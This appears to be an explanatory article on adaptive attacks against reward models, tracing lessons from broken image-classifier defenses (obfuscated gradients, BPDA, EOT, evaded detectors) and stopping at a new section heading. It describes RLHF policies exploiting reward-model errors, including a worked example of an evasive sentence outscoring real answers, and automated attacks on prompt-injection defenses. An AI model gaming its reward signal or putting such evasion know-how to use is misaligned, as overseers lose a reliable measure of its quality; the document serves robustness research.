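# Adaptive attacks on reward models: what the failures of image-classifier defenses teach

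## Reward models, adversarial examples and the policy as attacker

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers of language models train one because they need far more judgements than people could supply. A second model, the policy, then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

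A reward model only imitates human judgement, and it badly overrates some responses. Training a policy against it tends to find them. Several research groups now publish reward models, or recipes for training them, that they describe as robust to this. Computer vision had a similar problem in the 2010s, when most proposed defenses for image classifiers failed soon after someone wrote an attack tailored to them. How far that experience applies to reward models depends on what a reward model is, what it means to attack one, and how its makers test it.

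### Training on preference pairs

The raw material is a set of comparisons. Each has a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

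If one response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability comes out at about 0.82. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the average negative logarithm of this probability. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the loss in its standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

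In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator preferred the higher-scoring response and 1.70 if the annotator preferred the other one, so a wrong ranking changes the weights much more than a right one. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss. The loss constrains scores only on the responses in the data set. On a response unlike any of them, the score depends on how the network extrapolates.

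The gold reward is the judgement that the reward model should imitate. Human labels are expensive, so experiments often use another model in place of people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then measure the "true" quality of any response at any time. However, the gold reward in such an experiment is itself a neural network, and the set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

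### Optimizing against the score

The policy usually maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}\big)$$

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has changed since training began. It is zero for an unchanged policy. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per nat. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), like many other papers, explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to its starting point for the reward model to remain reliable.

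However, the KL penalty only discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point and doesn't prevent it. The objective has an exact solution, given in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response scored one point too high gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight it would have under the correct score. The error may still not matter if the starting policy almost never produces that response, but it matters a great deal if the policy produces it once in ten thousand samples.

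Best-of-n selection puts optimization pressure on the reward model without any training. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The resulting KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000.

With both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall while the reward model's own score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the curve $d(a - bd)$ fitted the gold reward well, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked it up to $n = 60{,}000$. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty brought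 no measurable gain in gold reward at a given KL divergence. It acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

The amount of preference data limits how far a developer can safely optimize against a reward model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). In the paper's model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data. With ten times as many comparisons, it can rise by about 2.3 nats. The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is surely false for real text, but the law closely fitted the paper's experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

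These statements are about averages over a policy's responses, so they don't limit how bad a single response can be. Gao and colleagues also note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

### From changed pixels to overrated text

Research on worst-case inputs began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a classifier labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels $x$ that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The altered photographs, which they called adversarial examples, looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled every one shown in the paper an ostrich. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable,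 while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Finding these inputs soon became cheap. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed one step. They computed the gradient of the classifier's loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which small changes raise the loss fastest, and moved every pixel by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ according to its sign:

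$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong when $\epsilon$ was a quarter of the pixel range. The paper compares such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but are exposed as a facade elsewhere.

The usual formal definition of an adversarial example requires that the distance between $x$ and $x'$ be at most some small $\epsilon$ and that the model misclassify $x'$. The distance limit means that nobody has to relabel $x'$ by hand. A photograph of a panda with every pixel changed by less than one percent is still a photograph of a panda, so the original label is still correct.

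A reward model has no classes, and a response does not have to stay close to an original. The counterpart of an adversarial image is therefore a response with a high score and a low gold reward. Bukharin and colleagues produced such responses for three of the top models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs, and their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Without an original whose label still applies, a person or another model has to judge whether a response is bad.

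### What the attacker knows and may do

Whether an attack counts against a claim of robustness depends on the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For a reward model, the threat model might specify an attacker who wants a response that outscores a typical good answer although human graders would call it worse, who knows how the reward model works, and who may submit any 10,000 texts of up to 500 words each.

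Attackers fall into two main groups according to what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use both kinds of attack on reward models. Their white-box attack, HotFlip, needs the weights because it uses gradients to choose which word fragments to swap. Their other attacks scramble characters or substitute words suggested by another language model, and need only the scores. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that even a black-box attacker knows the design of the defense.

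### Three ways to test a scorer

The familiar test of a reward model is its accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. This measures how well the model ranks the kind of responses that annotators happened to compare.

A tester can also replay, unchanged, responses that fooled earlier reward models. This transferred set of known exploits checks whether they still work. In an adaptive attack, the tester instead studies the finished reward model, including any defense it has, and searches within the threat model for new inputs that exploit it.

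A reward model can be accurate on a fixed test set and still fail when an attacker searches for its errors. Tamber and colleagues picked 100 prompts on which every reward model in their comparison had ranked the good response above three rejected ones, so accuracy on those prompts was perfect by construction. They then edited the rejected responses, keeping the edits that raised the score. Against the reward model without any special training, the edited responses outscored the good one in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the kind of edit. A general-purpose search was enough because that model had no defense to study. Replaying old exploits can also miss errors that a direct attack finds. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that one small digit classifier misread 6.6% of the images they had crafted against a similar network, and 100% of those they had crafted against the classifier itself.

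A hypothetical example shows how a reward model can pass two of these tests and fail the adaptive attack. Suppose a team's older reward models gave long responses high scores regardless of content. To discourage padding, the team builds a new model that scores each sentence separately and averages the scores, so that adding sentences doesn't in itself raise the result. The new model ranks 910 of 1,000 held-out preference pairs correctly, about as many as competing models. The team then replays 500 responses that fooled the older models, most of them padded or repetitive, and only 12 still outscore an ordinary good answer.

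Then an attacker reads the description of the defense, which averages scores over sentences. The average is highest when a response contains only its best sentence, so the attacker needs just one sentence that scores well on every prompt. After a few hundred tries, the attacker finds "This depends on several factors, so please check the official guidance." When the question is how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator, a full answer with times and temperatures scores 0.5 and the evasion scores 2.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives an 82% probability that people prefer the evasion. The same sentence outscores the full answer on 97 of 100 prompts. The held-out pairs didn't reveal this weakness because annotators had compared full answers with other full answers. The team's collection of old exploits didn't reveal it either, because one-line evasions scored badly under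 reward models that favored length, so nobody had collected one.

### The policy as attacker

An ordinary RLHF run is, among other things, a search for the reward model's errors, even though nobody intends to fool the reward model. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The update doesn't distinguish between scores earned by quality and scores that result from the reward model's mistakes. If the evasive sentence from the invented case turns up once in a thousand samples, the update makes it more frequent, so the next batch contains more of it, and the cycle repeats. In threat-model terms, this is a black-box search with an enormous number of queries, and it adapts to the particular reward model used in training. Tamber and colleagues accordingly call the policy an "adaptive adversary", though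 researchers disagree about whether a normal training run is a sufficient test of robustness.

The policy resembles an attacker only up to a point. It is constrained by the KL penalty, starts from fluent text, and has no description of the defense to reason from. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to responses drifting away from the reward model's training data. They reserved the word "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates the reward model, and thought the 1.2 and 6 billion parameter policies in their experiments were too weak to do that. They thought stronger systems might one day be able to, and that their curves might then no longer hold.

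Researchers saw the parallel with adversarial examples early. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which the experimenters froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward-model score rose while its actual game score collapsed. They suggest that vulnerability to adversarial inputs could be one cause of such failures, but note that an agent in a game can't feed arbitrary images to the reward model and has to produce them by playing. That obstacle mostly disappears for a language model, because the policy writes the text that the reward model scores.

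Their agenda also proposed training agents to search for the reward model's errors, much as red teams probe an organization's security. People would review the failures and add them to the training data. Leike and colleagues cautioned that adversarial perturbations had no rigorous general definition and that the extra labels might be too expensive. Amodei and others had proposed a version of this idea in 2016 but, according to Bukharin and colleagues, never implemented it. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy of this kind. They believed they were the first to generate adversarial examples for leading reward models without relying on human knowledge of the weak spots.

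## Adaptive attacks and gradient obfuscation in image classifiers

A search for a model's errors can find nothing because the errors are rare or because the search is poorly suited to the model. For years, researchers who defended image classifiers confused the two. They ran the standard attacks of the time against a new defense, saw most of them fail, and reported that the defense was robust.

The standard attack in these evaluations is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the one-step gradient method from 2014 many times with a small step, and after each step it moves the image back inside the permitted range around the original:

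$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to a pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set $\epsilon$ to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.031. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Because PGD depends entirely on the gradient, a defense can raise this figure either by removing the classifier's errors or by spoiling the gradient, which leaves the errors in place.

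### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if it is designed after the defense is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defense, and is restricted only by the threat model. Even a strong attack from 2017, run unchanged, is therefore not adaptive against a defense from 2018. If the defenders then repair the defense, someone has to design a new attack against the repaired version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data that a machine-learning team sets aside until the end.

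They also do not count slowness as robustness. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds on one classifier and one second on another, the first is no more robust than the second. Defenders also have a heavier burden of proof than attackers, because they have to show that no attack can work, while a single working attack is enough to refute their claim.

One attack rarely finds every error, so Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and reporting the average over the best attack on each image. Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on the same ten images. The first causes errors on images 1 to 3, the second on images 4 to 6, and the third on images 7 to 9. The classifier still gets seven images right under each attack, so an evaluator who reports only the most damaging attack would put robust accuracy at 70%. But the classifier gets only image 10 right under all three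 attacks, so its robust accuracy is 10%.

In symbols, let $s_{a,i}$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about image $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The careless evaluator computes the left-hand side below and the rule asks for the right-hand side, which is never larger:

$$\min_{a}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{a,i} \;\;\geq\;\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a}\; s_{a,i}$$

The rule is fair to the defender because a white-box attacker can try everything on a private copy and submit whatever works. But it uses a larger attack budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three language models attacked other language models acting as agents. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them found alone, with three times the attack budget.

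Evaluating attacks on a randomized classifier takes extra care because the classifier can mislabel an image by chance. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one that mislabelled untouched test images 5 to 10% of the time. Even at 5%, an attacker who resubmits the same image fifty times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error without having found an adversarial example. To guard against such chance errors, Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter test to some randomized defenses, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

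### Obfuscated gradients and their remedies

Gradient masking can arise accidentally during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking caused by the way a defense works, and they describe three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains an operation without a useful derivative. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and PGD stands still. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended classifier exactly as it is to obtain an output, but replaces the troublesome operation with a smooth stand-in when working backward to the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier behind it, then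 $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The real operation has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues put the stand-in there too, the attack became many times weaker against some defenses or failed. With BPDA they defeated JPEG compression and similar clean-up methods, including some that use randomness. The strongest of these had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the attack reduced it to 0%.

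Stochastic gradients come from random components in the classifier or in its treatment of the image. The gradient differs from one run to the next, and a step that helps against one random draw may be useless against another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over many draws $t_1,\dots,t_k$ of the random transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

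One ImageNet defense enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly bigger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of these and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker can estimate the average gradient over all the combinations by drawing a fresh sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues did this and reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

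Vanishing and exploding gradients appear when a defense runs a long computation before it classifies, such as an optimization loop that feeds its own output back in. Differentiating through the loop multiplies one factor per repetition. Over 200 repetitions, a factor of 0.9 becomes less than a billionth and a factor of 1.1 becomes about 190 million. The attacker can instead search over a different variable $z$, a technique called reparameterization. The attacker picks a differentiable function $h$ such that the loop leaves every image $h(z)$ unchanged, and then needs to differentiate only through $f(h(z))$, where $f$ is the classifier.

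There is less evidence for reparameterization than for the other two remedies. Athalye and colleagues used it on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce and classifies the replacement. They searched the images the network can produce for ones that resembled the original and fooled the classifier. A perfect replacement step would leave these images unchanged, so the attack always succeeded against that idealized defense. But the actual replacement step is imprecise and changed the images enough to undo the attack. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time. BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model in a comparably long computation, and cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

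### Thermometer encoding

One of the defenses in the study makes the image discrete, and scorers of text, whose inputs are discrete from the outset, invite the same mistake in testing. Its designers started from the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way. To break this linearity, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness $x$, a number between 0 and 1, with a row of $l$ binary digits:

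$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1,\dots,l$$

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The 1s fill in from the left, like the column of a thermometer, and the classifier receives only these digits.

The encoding removes some of the attacker's freedom, but the attacker can still change a great deal. A pixel at 0.66 can move anywhere between 0.629 and 0.691 without changing a digit. But a pixel at 0.68 can cross the threshold at 0.7, and if brightness values are evenly spread, more than half of all pixels lie within 0.031 of some threshold. The attacker lacks a gradient for choosing which pixels to change, because the digits are constant between thresholds and jump at them.

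Ordinary PGD does not run on discretely encoded inputs, so the designers built an attack that does, called logit-space projected gradient ascent. Under that attack, a classifier with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Adding adversarial training, with examples generated by seven steps of the same attack, raised accuracy to 80%.

Their own results pointed to a problem. Adversarial examples made against a different classifier and reused unchanged lowered accuracy to 67%, which was further than attacks with full access to the defended model had lowered it.

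Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA. As a stand-in for the step function they took a ramp:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

For a brightness of 0.66 the ramp gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up restores 1111110000. (The paper prints a function that rounds down, which would turn them all into zeros, but the intended relation is clear.) The attack computes the classifier's output from the real digits but uses the slope of the ramp to compute the gradient. That slope is 1 for every level below the pixel's brightness and 0 for the others, so the estimated gradient for this pixel is the sum of the loss gradients for its first six digits. The estimate is crude because it leaves out the seventh digit, the next to flip if the pixel gets brighter.

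Without adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy from 50% to 0%, and to 1% when the attacker could change pixels only half as much. With adversarial training, it reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training on ordinary pixels keeps 47% accuracy under the same limit on pixel changes, so the encoding made the classifier less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the classifier had trained only against a comparatively weak attack and had no protection against a stronger one.

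### Nine defenses at one conference

ICLR 2018 accepted nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked each one under its own paper's threat model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks overcame six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defense | What obstructs the gradient | Data set | Accuracy under attack |
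|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Step function | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Nearest-neighbor search | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable and random processing | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long computation in a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
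| Defense-GAN | Optimization loop | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and others) | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10, smaller changes | 15% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the data sets and limits differ, and the first row gives the result for the encoding without adversarial training. The last two defenses train on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had reported. They also note that the evaluation of the classifier with 47% accuracy included every check for gradient masking on their list.

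Local intrinsic dimensionality is a detector, a test that tries to recognize adversarial images and reject them. It measures how an image's internal representation sits among those of its neighbors. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors in their 2017 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In the original evaluation of local intrinsic dimensionality, an adaptive attack that also minimized the suspicious measurement never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues succeeded with a simpler attack, which ignored the detector and searched for images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images as harmless, compared with 98% of untouched images. The adaptive attack had failed because its gradient was based on the image's current nearest neighbors, which change as the image changes.

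### Five warning signs, and a defense that shows none

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients. Each is a result that should be impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly:

1. A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can.
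3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, for instance of 100,000 points near an image, finds errors where the gradient-based attack finds none.
5. Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

Signs of gradient masking are easy to misread. A 2019 paper on a defense that combines many classifiers through error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of $\epsilon = 0.5$. The paper presented the decline in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against masking. But at $\epsilon = 0.5$ an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray, so no classifier can beat chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took the reported accuracy as a sign of masking. They found that a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the code made the gradient numerically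 unstable. After they removed it and repeated the attack for each wrong class and from several starting points, accuracy at the usual limit fell from 57% to under 5%.

Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five symptoms as proof that a defense didn't mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that it misses. The defense, Parametric Noise Injection, adds random noise inside the network and adjusts the amount during training. Its designers reported that it showed none of the five symptoms.

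Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Under ordinary PGD with $\epsilon = 4/255$, the plain network kept 50.9% accuracy and one with noise kept 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. All sixteen noisy variants they tested were less accurate than their plain counterparts against PGD with averaged gradients. They recommend adding this averaging to the checks, but concede that the longer list may still miss cases.

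### Defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

Defenders took the criticism seriously. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested against an adaptive attack before publication rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and kept all thirteen in the paper regardless of the outcome. They circumvented every one, although ten of the thirteen original papers had included an adaptive analysis. Twelve of the teams behind the defenses confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not reply.

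The technical tools were old by then, but people had chosen and run them badly. They often took an attack that had beaten an earlier defense and applied it to a new one without checking whether it was still suitable.

*k-Winners-Take-All* deliberately disrupts the gradient. In each layer the network keeps only the largest values, a tenth of them in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly. *k-Winners-Take-All* claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training. It tested the defense with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy, which it considered the strongest black-box attack.

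Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated sharply and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then plotted the loss close to a test image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so the gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it. They therefore estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The replayed examples had been a weak test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

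*The Odds are Odd* is a detector with an appealing premise, namely that random noise disturbs a classifier's verdict on adversarial images more than on ordinary ones. Let $z(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $y$ the class it predicts. For every other class $i$, the detector computes

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

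where $\delta$ is random noise. The second term is the predicted class's lead without noise, and the first is its average lead with noise, with the sign reversed. The sum is the lead that noise destroys. If an ordinary photograph leads by 5 points without noise and 4.5 with it, the sum is 0.5. PGD produces extreme confidence, perhaps a lead of 20 that noise cuts to 5, for a sum of 15. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two classes. There the lead might be 0.1 and turn into a deficit of 3 under noise, for a sum of 3.1. Both kinds of image stand out.

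The designers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD over the noise, which lowers $s_1$ but leaves the abnormal confidence in $s_2$. Tramèr and colleagues stopped maximizing the error and instead changed the attacked image until its raw scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The classifier's confidence on the resulting images was normal, and the detector caught 17% of them, compared with an advertised 71.4%. In a version that took more compute and used ten sources of noise, it caught 10%. After they averaged the matching objective over the noise, it caught none, even though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake. The detector had learned to recognize features of existing attacks that a new attack need not have.

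Tramèr and colleagues initially expected *Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, the hardest target on the list, to resist their attacks. The defense gives each class its own adversarially trained detector. An ordinary classifier names a class, and the detector for that class can reject the image. To attack the defense, its designers first made the classifier err and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the named class matters, so if the classifier calls a cat a dog, raising the truck detector's score doesn't help. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack objective inconsistent, because it can rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. They instead fixed one wrong class in advance, made the classifier name it, raised the score of that class's detector alone, and repeated this for each of the other wrong classes. Accuracy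 fell from 30% to 11%. They doubt that a better attack would bring it much lower, since the defense is simple and extra steps and restarts changed little.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new ideas to break another defense, an ensemble of networks trained to disagree. Its designers claimed 48% accuracy against ten-step attacks. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. With three attempts per image, accuracy fell to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to a method that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

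### Can a program do the attacker's work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". For any attack, they argue, someone can build a useless defense that happens to stop it, so no fixed tool can determine whether a defense works. The tool they had in mind was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020 and which runs several different attacks without manual tuning. Of the four defenses that both papers covered, AutoAttack only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the other defenses, including the detectors.

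AutoAttack nevertheless became the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks entries by their accuracy under it. A 2024 defense showed how much such a score can overstate robustness. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, feeds a classifier noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Attacks on the defended model also produced recognizable features of the target class, which is typical of robust classifiers.

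Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its released code. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on the harder CIFAR-100. They then built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. Next they made a copy of the defense that was easier to attack, replacing its unusual rule for combining layers with a simple average. Images made to fool the copy cut the real defense's accuracy to 32.6%. This attack was both transferred and adaptive, since they built the copy specifically to defeat this defense. Averaging over the defense's randomness lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and further tuning lowered it to 11.3%. Finally, taking the better of two attacks on each image left 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The test covered only 100 images per data set,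 but the gap between AutoAttack and the final attack is far too large to be chance.

The attackers also made a mistake, which Fort found. In the first version of their report, the attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times too large. The figures above come from the corrected version, for which one program saved the altered images and a separate program checked them. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is still the only defense without mathematical guarantees that has held up. The other defenses that have held up either prove a bound on the effect of small changes or average many noisy predictions to obtain a probabilistic guarantee.

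Robustness on a leaderboard has not carried over to widely used products either. In May 2026, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran plain PGD on public image models and passed the resulting images to commercial systems whose weights they did not have (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*). The attacks succeeded 22 to 100% of the time across six models in tests of mistaken identity and of evading filters for sexual content.

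Unlike AutoAttack, which is a fixed program, a language-model agent that reads a defense's code and writes an attack for it could in principle satisfy the definition of an adaptive attacker. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) tested this on 51 published implementations of image defenses and 24 tidy versions from a self-study course. The agent had to run the defense, make it differentiable, take one gradient step and then extend that step to a full attack. It succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value.

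The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded against 11 of the 51 real implementations. It got 31 running in the required form and made 22 differentiable, so most of its failures came at these early stages. Another model broke 18 of the 24 course versions, so messy code was a large part of the difficulty. But when a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Carlini and colleagues tested models from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what later agents can do.

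More recent work has moved to attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that against image defenses, a person who wrote and ran a short program did far better than anyone working by hand, whereas against language models, expert humans still routinely outperform automated attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports progress in automating attacks on language models. Its agents start from a library of more than 30 white-box attack methods and repeatedly propose and test changes. The resulting algorithms outperformed every method in the library. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defense.

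Automated attacks have had mixed results against finished defenses. *AutoDojo* (2026) examines defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. Five defenses had held almost completely against a fixed set of injections, but its automated attack succeeded more often against four of them. *APEX* (2026), which describes a newer defense, reports that the same tool was hardly more successful than the original injections with the model used. It therefore leaves the tool out of its reported stress tests, and cautions that the finding applies only to that combination of attack and model. When an automated attack fails, as when PGD fails, the defense may be strong or the attack may not have found a way around it.

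## Searching discrete text for responses a reward model overrates

An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing every pixel slightly in the direction given by the gradient. Words can't be changed slightly, so attacks on reward models either use the gradient only to pick candidate edits or rely on the model's scores alone.

### Why a gradient step does not produce text

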